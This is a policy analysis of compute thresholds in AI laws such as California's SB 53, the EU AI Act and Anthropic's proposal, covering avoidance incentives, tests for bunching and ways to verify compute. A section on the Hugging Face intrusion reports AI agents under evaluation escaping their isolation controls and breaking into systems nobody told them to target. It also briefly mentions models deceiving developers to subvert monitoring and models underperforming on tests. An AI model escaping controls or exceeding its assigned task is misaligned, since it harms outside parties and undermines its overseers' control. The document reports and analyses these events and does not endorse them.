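These numbers roughly indicate what would happen if developers ignored the thresholds. If the count of models above 10^26 rose from two in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028, it would reach about 7 by mid-2026 with constant percentage growth, or about 11 if the number of new models rose by equal steps. "A handful" is at or below the bottom of that range, but the phrase is too vague to show that the forecast was wrong.

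A real shortfall in models above the thresholds would be notable, because Kumar and Manning expect their median forecast to be too low. Epoch's database, which includes only models that meet a test of notability, such as a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users, misses some models. Developers might be getting more from each operation, spending more of their compute on serving customers, or disclosing less, so that outsiders don't recognise large models as large. Kumar and Manning also mention avoidance, noting that the rules could make releasing models above the thresholds less attractive, in which case their forecast would be too high.

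The forecast isn't a direct count of the models that a law covers. It includes models released only in China, as well as image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose under the EU Act. It leaves out models that other companies modify.

### Two claims about the models of 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which he credited to better algorithms. He didn't give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic counts FLOP. He added that the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

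A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a burden on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The article gives no method for that figure either.

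Both claims can be compared with past growth in training compute. According to Kumar and Manning, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the compute used for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest models would use between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Sacks's figure is lower and implies growth of about 2.7-fold a year. A Claude model below 10^26 FLOP would have used less than twice as much compute as Gemini Ultra did three years earlier.

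Both claims can be true. Sacks was describing the whole industry's leading models, and McCandlish was referring to "most" of one company's models. If a developer released ten models in a year and six were small, cheap versions, most of its models would be below 10^26 even if the other four had each used 10^27. Small versions would be below the threshold whatever the law required, since customers buy them for their speed and price. McCandlish's statement would be much more informative if it covered Anthropic's largest model of each generation.

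Differences in counting could also explain some of the gap. McCandlish may have left out synthetic data generation, and outsiders may have counted the inactive parameters of mixture-of-experts models.

Both men also had a position to defend. A low figure for Claude supports Anthropic's case that 10^26 is too high to cover capable models, while a high figure for the industry supports Sacks's case that 10^25 would cover too many. I would not rely much on either number without a compute total for a named model and the method used to calculate it.

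Anthropic's support for a threshold of 10^25 makes deliberate avoidance less plausible, because a company that wanted to escape reporting would gain nothing from a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of its own models. It doesn't rule avoidance out, because a company that already pays for compliance loses little when the same duties reach its smaller rivals. Such a company could favour the lower threshold in public and still keep training runs below the higher one while that remains in force.

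### Telling efficiency from avoidance

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that training compute can fall for reasons unrelated to a reporting threshold. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. No American law at the time would have required OpenAI to report GPT-5 for exceeding 10^26 operations, because President Trump had revoked the federal reporting order and California didn't pass SB 53 until September. Bills with that threshold were pending in California and New York, but a company that had already crossed it would have gained little by using less compute for its next model.

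A new model that uses less compute than the one before it is weak evidence of avoidance. Several models with totals just below the threshold would be better evidence. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and a developer's models used 9.2 × 10^25, 9.5 × 10^25 and 9.7 × 10^25, the pattern would be hard to explain except as avoidance, because better algorithms wouldn't cause three training runs to stop at nearly the same total. With totals of 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25, the threshold probably didn't matter much.

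A developer's internal forecasts could also help show whether it kept a training run below the threshold. In the notch model, if a developer stops at the threshold but would otherwise have used r times as much compute, the next dollar it spent on compute would have returned r dollars. For example, if a company stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations when its own projections put the return on the next dollar of training at $1.50, the model implies that it would otherwise have chosen a run about 50% larger.

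A company with too few chips may also have an innocent reason to stop training while the return is still $1.50, because it can earn $1.60 by using the same chips to serve customers. An investigator would need to compare the return on training with the return on the next best use. This comparison matters in practice, since Kumar and Manning assume that developers spend 60% to 70% of their compute on things other than training models for release.

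If developers were changing their training to avoid reporting, the evidence would be in the categories of compute that the law leaves out. Suppose a developer's counted compute fell from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations in the year after a state law took effect, while the compute it spent on generating synthetic data rose from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. The total would be 1.3 × 10^26 in both years. This could still be a coincidence, because many developers have good technical reasons to use more synthetic data. A similar shift at companies far above the threshold would suggest that technical reasons explain the change, because those companies gain nothing from moving 3 × 10^25 operations into another category.

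The timing of a training run that stays below a threshold is limited evidence of the developer's motive, because a new training method and a new law can arrive in the same quarter. A developer can also be motivated by both efficiency and the threshold. Its researchers might find a way to match their target with 9 × 10^25 operations, and its lawyers might then advise against using the saved compute to train a better model. An email from those lawyers would show the motive more directly than any estimate of compute, but it would probably become public only through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

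### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

A company that stays below California's threshold does not have to report serious incidents, so how much it gains by staying below depends on which incidents count. The first prominent test of what counts came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target.

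Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports California's position that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". On its own, that phrase could refer to the compute threshold, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident is enough to explain California's position.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the definition covers only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Nothing in OpenAI's account of the break-in suggests that anyone was hurt or the damage came near the $1 billion in the statute. An intrusion that injured nobody and did limited damage would not have been reportable on these grounds, even if the models had used 10^28 operations.

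The statute's remaining category, which doesn't require any injury, covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case comes closer to fitting this category, because the models defeated controls during an evaluation meant to test hacking, not deception. But breaking out of a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer. An official could also have doubted that the episode showed a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither objection depends on the size of the model.

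The compute threshold would have mattered only if the models involved were below it. If McCandlish is right, that is possible in principle, because a highly capable model can use less than 10^26 operations. There is no public total for the models OpenAI was testing, so one can conclude only that the narrow definition was sufficient, not whether the compute threshold was a second obstacle.

Governor Newsom's response also suggests that his office did not blame the compute threshold. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refer to AI agents that worked, sometimes independently and sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order asked for recommendations on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover loss of control "such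 as the Hugging Face attack". A wider definition would not fix a problem with the compute threshold.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They removed an independent audit that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, so changing the threshold now requires a new statute. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

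### What California's review recommended

The order gave state agencies until 16 November 2026 to produce their recommendations, and the governor published them two days later. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order them to use it in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

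CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies so that developers could not choose lenient ones. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

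The state could not learn from that last disclosure whether a model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. An AI system that writes code or runs experiments for researchers uses computing power, but most of that work doesn't train the next model. A developer could report the figure accurately without disclosing any model's training compute.

These proposals could change the reward for staying below the compute threshold, though none would move the threshold itself. If the stricter duties applied only above 10^26 operations, K in the notch model would rise. For example, if independent testing and wider incident reporting raised K from $1.4 million to $10.8 million, developers that wanted to exceed the threshold by up to 50% would gain by staying below it, instead of only those that wanted to exceed it by up to 17%. Baseline standards that really applied to every AI company would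 have the opposite effect, because a developer could not escape them by training a smaller model.

The choice between these two designs is still open. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others (Ziosi, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also calls on the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The governor's recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until the legislature returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

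### A test for bunching

Researchers could look for avoidance across the industry with the bunching estimator that economists apply to firms. They would need a list of AI models with each one's training compute and release date, and would count the models in bins by training compute. Since developers think about compute in multiples, the bins should have equal widths on a logarithmic scale. For example, one bin could run from 8.3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and the next from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26.

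Let b be the number of models in the bin just below a threshold and a the number in the bin just above. The share below is

s = b / (a + b)

If developers ignore the threshold, s should be close to one-half. If some keep their training runs below it, b rises, a falls and s increases. The researcher would calculate s separately for models released before and after each law and take the difference.

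The expectation of one-half follows from a pattern that Kumar and Manning found in data from 2017 to 2023. The share of a year's training compute that went to models of size m or smaller was approximately (m/M)^k, where M is the size of the year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models that are ten times larger use ten times as much compute as a group, but each one also uses ten times as much, so the number of models is the same. Every bin of equal logarithmic width below the largest model should then hold about the same number of models.

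A change in s could still have another cause, such as a general move towards smaller models. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation at placebo thresholds, which are amounts of compute that trigger no duties, such as 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The estimate of the law's effect is

E = (s after − s before at the real threshold) − (the average of the same difference at the placebo thresholds)

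Onji used a similar check in Japan when he ran his tests on years without a tax threshold.

It is harder to find a period before the laws that the threshold could not have affected. The federal order set its threshold at 10^26 operations before any known model had been trained with that much compute. The order ended in January 2025, but the outgoing administration had issued an export rule with the same threshold that month. The government later withdrew the rule, and California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Researchers therefore have at most eight months in which 10^26 had little legal significance, and only two publicly available models were above it in April 2025.

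The EU threshold has a similar problem. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, so a developer planning a model in 2024 could already take the threshold of 10^25 FLOP into account. Models that large were new in December 2023.

Epoch's database lags behind releases by several months, so Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their analysis. For the same reason, a researcher who ran the test in December 2026 would have an incomplete record for much of the first year of California's law.

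### How little the test could detect today

Too few models are close to the threshold for the test to work. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If models are equally dense around 10^26, about 1.2 a year would fall between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26, and another 1.2 in the equivalent range just below 10^26. A 20% cut in compute is slightly more than a developer could justify at that threshold, based on the compliance estimates.

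Suppose first that researchers knew every total exactly. If all developers that wanted to use up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations stopped at the threshold, every model in the two bins would be in the lower one. Five models in a row would land in the lower bin by chance about 3% of the time, so the test could detect the change in a little over two years. If only half of the developers stopped, the share of models in the lower bin would rise from 50% to 75%. Researchers would need about 23 models for an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, which would take almost ten years.

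These calculations leave out the comparison with earlier models and placebo thresholds, which would add noise. A fuller list of models would shorten the wait, but even with twice as many models as the forecast suggests, it would still be about five years.

Researchers have to estimate the totals. The table below shows how many extra models would appear to be below 10^26 in an average year if every developer in the 20% range cut back. The errors are assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an error of a factor of 2 means about two-thirds of estimates are between half and twice the true value.

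| Typical error in the estimates | Extra models that appear to be below the threshold each year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.06 |

If compute estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, then even if every developer in this range avoided the threshold, the number of models that appear below it would rise by only about one every 16 years. A model that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would have a 47% chance of appearing above 10^26, while one that used 1.2 × 10^26 would have a 40% chance of appearing below it.

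Estimates can also produce false bunching. Someone with little information about a model may round its compute to 10^26, exactly the threshold. A researcher might also rely on a company's statement. If Epoch recorded Claude models as just under 10^26 because McCandlish had said they were below that number, an excess of models under the threshold would only reflect his claim.

Outside estimates could reveal a much larger response. If developers avoided the whole range from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, about ten models a year would be missing, and estimation errors of a factor of 2 could not hide the entire gap. But under the notch model's assumptions, a developer that wanted to use 5 × 10^26 operations would lose about $405 million by stopping at 10^26. Every estimate of compliance costs is far lower, and avoiding those costs could justify only cuts in compute that are far too small for the test to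 detect.

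## Rules and checks that reduce the gain from staying below

A developer that trains a little less to stay below a threshold gets a slightly weaker model, and the public may lose almost nothing. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, saving the cost of compliance work would justify shrinking a training run that would otherwise have exceeded the threshold by at most about 17%, or roughly five weeks of growth in the compute of the largest models.

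The harm from staying below the threshold depends on what models below it can do. If dangerous abilities appear only well above the threshold, a developer that stops short avoids paperwork on a fairly harmless model. But if better methods produce those abilities at half the threshold, regulators learn nothing about a whole class of capable models, most of whose developers never had to think about the law. Reporting less compute than a run used can do more harm than training a smaller model, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is just as capable if its developer counts only 9 × 10^25.

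Suppose the duties cost $1.4 million per model. If they reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, they prevent $1 million of expected damage, which is less than they cost. If they reduce it by 1 percentage point, they prevent $10 million, and the public loses when a developer avoids them. Nobody has measured how much the duties reduce this chance, so the case for spending much money to prevent bunching rests on judgment.

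### Moving the threshold or breaking it up

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would make avoidance far more expensive for the largest developers. In the notch model, a developer that wants to use 10^26 operations loses about $140 million by stopping at 10^25. But smaller companies would be near the new threshold and could stay below it at little cost by modestly cutting their compute. The duties would also cover more models, about twice as many by the end of 2028 on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. A student model distilled with 2 × 10^24 operations would still be below both thresholds.

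Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would nearly eliminate bunching. A training run of that size costs about $1 billion, so avoiding $1.4 million in compliance costs would justify cutting compute only for a developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by less than about 5%. But the law would also no longer cover models trained with 9 × 10^26 operations, so a lack of bunching doesn't show that legislators chose the right threshold.

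A legislature could instead divide the duties into steps. Suppose crossing a single threshold at 10^26 costs $10.8 million, enough to deter developers that want up to 1.5 × 10^26. The same cost could be spread over three equal steps, at 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26:

| Step | Cost of crossing | Preferred compute at which stopping short pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $3.6 million | Up to 1.28 × 10^26 |
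| 2 × 10^26 | $3.6 million | Up to 2.39 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^26 | $3.6 million | Up to 4.55 × 10^26 |

With three thresholds instead of one, over a third more developers would stop short of a threshold, assuming their preferred amounts of compute are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. But the largest cut would fall from a third of the planned compute to about a fifth, and the total value lost to such cuts would fall by about half. The drawbacks are that the developer of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have only a third of the duties, and that developers would have three thresholds to dispute.

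If the rules apply only to large developers, small companies have no reason to stay below the compute threshold, because they have no obligations however much compute they use. The state laws measure size by revenue, which leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell. A test based on research spending would include it.

### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers only

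The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal published in June, combines a lower compute threshold with a test of developer size. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also exceed one of two dollar thresholds: $500 million in annual AI revenue, or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

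Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of enactment, they would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. Every six months, they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones they use internally. A covered company therefore couldn't keep its next model out of that report by training it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It could still avoid a system card, the detailed document that the proposal requires for certain new models above the threshold.

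Few developers would have a reason to stop just short of 10^25 FLOP under this design. Small companies would be exempt, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research probably wants to use far more than that for its main models. Companies would instead have a reason to stay below the dollar thresholds. A software company that adds a chatbot to an existing subscription has to decide how much of the price counts as AI revenue, and Spanish firms' behaviour at the tax authority's monitoring threshold suggests that some companies would choose a low figure. The proposal's scope provisions also do not mention affiliates, so a group might divide its revenue or research between subsidiaries. California's revenue test prevents this by combining affiliates' revenue.

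David Sacks has criticized the threshold at least twice. In October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that takes his side, quotes his warning that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

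The proposal's size test addresses much of Sacks's criticism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies above one of the two dollar amounts. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would be exempt, whatever model it fine-tuned. Sacks was criticising the draft bill, which could differ from the proposal. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as putting the proposal's ideas into effect and also says the proposal would reach only the largest developers.

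The objection is stronger for large companies that are not AI laboratories. Suppose a bank spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The proposal covers developers of models "requiring" more than 10^25 FLOP but doesn't say whether the bank's total includes the original developer's compute. If it does, a small amount of fine-tuning could subject the bank to all the duties. A rule like the EU's one-third criterion for modifiers would settle the question.

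Sacks is also right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on the smaller companies within the covered group. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 1% of its revenue, while one with $10 billion pays 0.05%. The size test exempts small companies without equalising the burden among large ones. His word "eventually" is also partly justified, because a company whose AI revenue doubles every year goes from $100 million to $500 million in less than two and a half years, although it is hardly a small firm by then.

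Sacks compares the threshold with leading models, which are trained with about 10^27 FLOP. If only such models were dangerous, a higher threshold would cover them while burdening other developers less. McCandlish's statement about Claude's training compute supports a lower one. With the size test in place, the dispute matters mostly for large companies with mid-sized models, which a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover but one of 10^27 would not.

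The choice of threshold would matter more if the duties were stricter. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to bar developers from using their frontier models to train later ones for 60 to 90 days. If that set a company back by the full period, it would lose as much ground as it would by cutting its compute to the threshold from 1.3 times that level (for 60 days) or 1.5 times (for 90 days). With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some developers might prefer to cut their compute. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company that wanted to use 10^26 would fall about 75 weeks behind by staying below the threshold, so it would accept the delay.

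### Looking at the model or the arrangement

A capability test covers a model based on what it can do, so a smaller training run, a better algorithm or a stronger teacher model doesn't help the developer avoid it. Anthropic's proposal suggests adding a capability threshold later, since dangerous models may come to need less compute. But testing costs more than counting operations, and Heim objects that it mostly has to wait for a finished model and that developers can game the scores. The regulator would also need people who can tell a weak model from a capable one that is underperforming.

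A law could use a low compute threshold only to decide which models to test. Suppose every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must take a $100,000 test, and one in five is found dangerous and owes duties costing $1.4 million. Crossing the threshold then costs $380,000 on average. A developer that is unsure how its model will test would stay below the threshold only if it would otherwise have used up to about 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. If every model owed the full duties, that figure would be 1.57 × 10^25. A developer that knows its model will be found dangerous still faces the full cost, so the test does least to discourage avoidance when the risk to the public is greatest.

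The EU can designate a model without using a fixed test score. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include a model's parameters, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

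The Commission can designate a distilled model or a model that generates long reasoning before it answers, neither of which the compute threshold reliably covers. This leaves providers with less certainty, because they can't calculate in advance whether their models will be designated. The Commission also has to learn enough about a model below the threshold to consider designating it, which is easier with a popular chatbot than with a model that a company uses only internally.

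The EU's systemic-risk criteria may stay vague for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed further rules on these criteria as "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether the rules would still appear in 2026.

A clause against artificial arrangements would target companies that divide one project on paper. A law could add up the compute of affiliates, or treat two training stages as one run if the companies planned them together. Tax codes often go further and let authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A similar rule for compute would cover two sister companies that each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, a case that California's text may not cover.

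A rule based on purpose would not affect a developer that simply trains with 9 × 10^25 operations, because a smaller run is not artificial. It would also miss companies that build on each other's work without an agreement. Enforcing it requires evidence from emails and contracts, and a company that fine-tunes open-weight models for ordinary reasons might need legal advice before each project. Adding up affiliates' compute takes less work, because ownership is easier to establish than motive.

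### Revising the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The same internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

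Bertuzzi calls the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023, and reports that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but he notes that updating it is difficult because providers want predictable rules.

A compute threshold may need to be raised as companies buy more chips and ordinary models pass it. It may also need to be lowered as algorithms improve, because models of a given ability then need fewer operations. Counting the models above 10^25 operations would show the Commission only the first effect. To detect the second, it would also have to find out what models just below the threshold can do.

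Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds assume researchers can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If she is right, a revised threshold will soon have the same problem as the old one. Her argument is stronger against a law that relies on compute alone than against one that uses compute to decide which models to examine, though even the second kind of law would miss a dangerous model below the threshold.

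A threshold that rises as the industry uses more compute also makes it easier for developers to keep avoiding it. A developer that now wants to use 6 × 10^26 operations loses about $575 million by stopping at 10^26, but only about $9.4 million if the threshold has risen to 5 × 10^26. That is still more than the estimated cost of compliance work, but a company worried about delay or disclosure might accept the loss.

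Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. Its draft bill would apparently give an agency little power to write rules. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who calls rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the bill and very strong in the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress. Bullock accepts that there can be reasons to limit rulemaking, since a president could use broad powers against a company he dislikes. But if only Congress can change the compute threshold, it may stay the same long after the technology has changed.

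### Checking a developer's figure

Better-designed rules can reduce what developers gain by staying below the threshold, but they can't show whether a developer's compute total is accurate. Checks on the total can, and some also expose lawful avoidance. That avoidance remains lawful, but legislators could use the information to change the definition.

| Check | Can it expose a false or missing report? | Can it expose lawful avoidance? |
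|---|---|---|
| Notification above the threshold | No, because a developer that claims to be below files nothing | No |
| Compute records and information requests | Yes, if officials compare the total with the underlying logs | Yes, if they also ask about work the law doesn't count |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the audit covers companies that claim to be below | Only if the auditor's task includes uncounted work |
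| Whistleblowers | Yes | Sometimes, including the motive |
| Cloud providers' records | Sometimes, when the chips could not have produced the reported total | Rarely |
| Ledger of all a company's computing | Yes | Yes, when the developer has moved work into an uncounted category |

The EU already requires some records below its threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must state the compute used for training in their technical documentation, and the AI Office can request that documentation and further information. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The main gap is open-source models, because their exemption from the documentation duty can depend on the compute total that officials would want to check.

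An American state could get a similar record by requiring a short compute statement from any developer above half the 10^26 threshold. A developer that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations but claimed 9 × 10^25 would have to put the false figure in writing. The requirement would also create a small incentive to stay below 5 × 10^25. If the statement cost $33,500 a year, as Rinehart's figures imply for the proposed federal reporting rule, a developer would gain by staying below that line only if it would otherwise exceed it by less than 4%. The statement should list compute used for synthetic data and other work separately, so that officials could see what the total leaves out.

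A written statement deters lying only if someone might check it. If a developer would save $1.4 million by under-reporting and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $14 million to remove the expected gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, though a scandal would add to the developer's losses. The EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with global revenue and repeated violations, which would help deter covered companies. But the proposal's ban on false statements covers safety frameworks, evaluations and required disclosures, and its list of disclosures does not include a compute total.

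### Auditors, insiders and cloud providers

In the Carnegie report, Ziosi et al. describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can check their claims. The aim is to produce better evidence about AI risks for future policy. These checks begin with companies that accept that the law covers them. To catch a developer that wrongly claims to be below the threshold, a law has to base audit selection on something other than the developer's own compute figure, such as revenue, research spending or a random draw.

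The auditor also needs a reason to be strict. Bullock points out that Anthropic's draft bill does not require auditors to have a government licence, and he expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill does require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Anthropic's June proposal had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

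Auditors need access as much as independence. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has given six staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. People with that access could in principle check a compute total against the training logs, but they assess what models can do and how risky they are. A legislature that wants them to check compute would have to make that part of their job. Bullock also warns that the draft bill's access provision may conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

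Employees can reveal things an auditor may not think to look for, such as a decision to relabel rejected samples as a failed experiment. They may also know why a developer stopped a run early. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers staff who deal with safety risks, so an engineer who operates the computing cluster may not be covered. Anthropic's proposal would protect employees and contractors who raise concerns about compliance. A whistleblower has a weaker case when the avoidance is lawful, because the company has broken no rule and the employee may still owe it confidentiality.

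Cloud providers hold records that the developer doesn't control. IBTimes UK describes a regulatory filing by SpaceX, which rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic. If each chip had the speed of an H100 and ran at 40% of its 16-bit peak, they could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic rents enough capacity to cross the threshold, but not that any model crossed it, because Anthropic can also use the chips to answer customers' questions or run experiments.

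Such records are more conclusive for small developers. If a company's rented chips could have performed at most 5 × 10^25 operations at full speed, and it owns no chips, it can't have trained a model above 10^26. To rely on this, a regulator would need records from every provider the company used, including foreign ones. Customers may object to the collection of these records because they don't want the state to know how much computing they buy.

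### A ledger of a company's computing

Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a fuller record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to verify whether AI companies are slowing down by moving computing power away from work that makes models more capable. Although they are not concerned with legal thresholds, their method would supply much of the information a regulator needs to check a training compute total.

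Each company would log every piece of work on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, the type of chip, the number of chip-hours, and the model and data involved. It would convert these hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. People and AI systems would then classify the work by whether it contributes to capabilities, and the company would estimate how much of its computing capacity sat idle. In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%, and smaller categories make up the rest.

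The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify it. Each report would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classified as not contributing to capabilities, with projects that used more computing proportionally more likely to be chosen. If a wrongly classified project accounted for 10% of that group's computing, a sample of 30 would include it about 96% of the time. If it accounted for 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report and about 91% over four. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was wrongly classified.

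Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against a company determined to mislead. They address three general kinds of weakness: incomplete or false records, computing outside the company's own systems, and wrong classification. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This is their own estimate for a proposed system, and a trial at a large company would be much better evidence.

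Even if the estimate is right, it applies to how chip-hours were divided, not to the number of operations in a training run. To calculate that number, an auditor would have to select the work that contributed to one model and multiply its chip-hours by the chips' speed and utilisation. A 6% error alone would put a run of 10^26 operations between 0.94 × 10^26 and 1.06 × 10^26, and uncertainty about utilisation would widen the range. An auditor could use the ledger to catch a developer that reported half its true total, but not to settle a dispute over 9.8 × 10^25 operations.

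The log would be particularly useful for synthetic data because it records whether the text a model generates feeds into training. An official could see that a developer had used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 to write the training data, even if California's definition counts only the first figure. The developer would not have broken the law, but the legislature would know how much compute its definition had left out.

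Suppliers' records could help an auditor test whether the ledger is complete. Over two weeks, 325,000 chips provide about 109 million chip-hours. If a company's ledger accounted for only 95 million at those sites, 13% would be missing, about twice the claimed error, and the auditor could ask about the missing chip-hours.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first publish the breakdown in their SB 53 frameworks, then move it to documents with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. Frequent publication would show rivals how a company divides its computing, which could increase the gain from staying below any threshold that triggered the duty to publish. A regulator that only wanted to check training totals could receive those figures confidentially.
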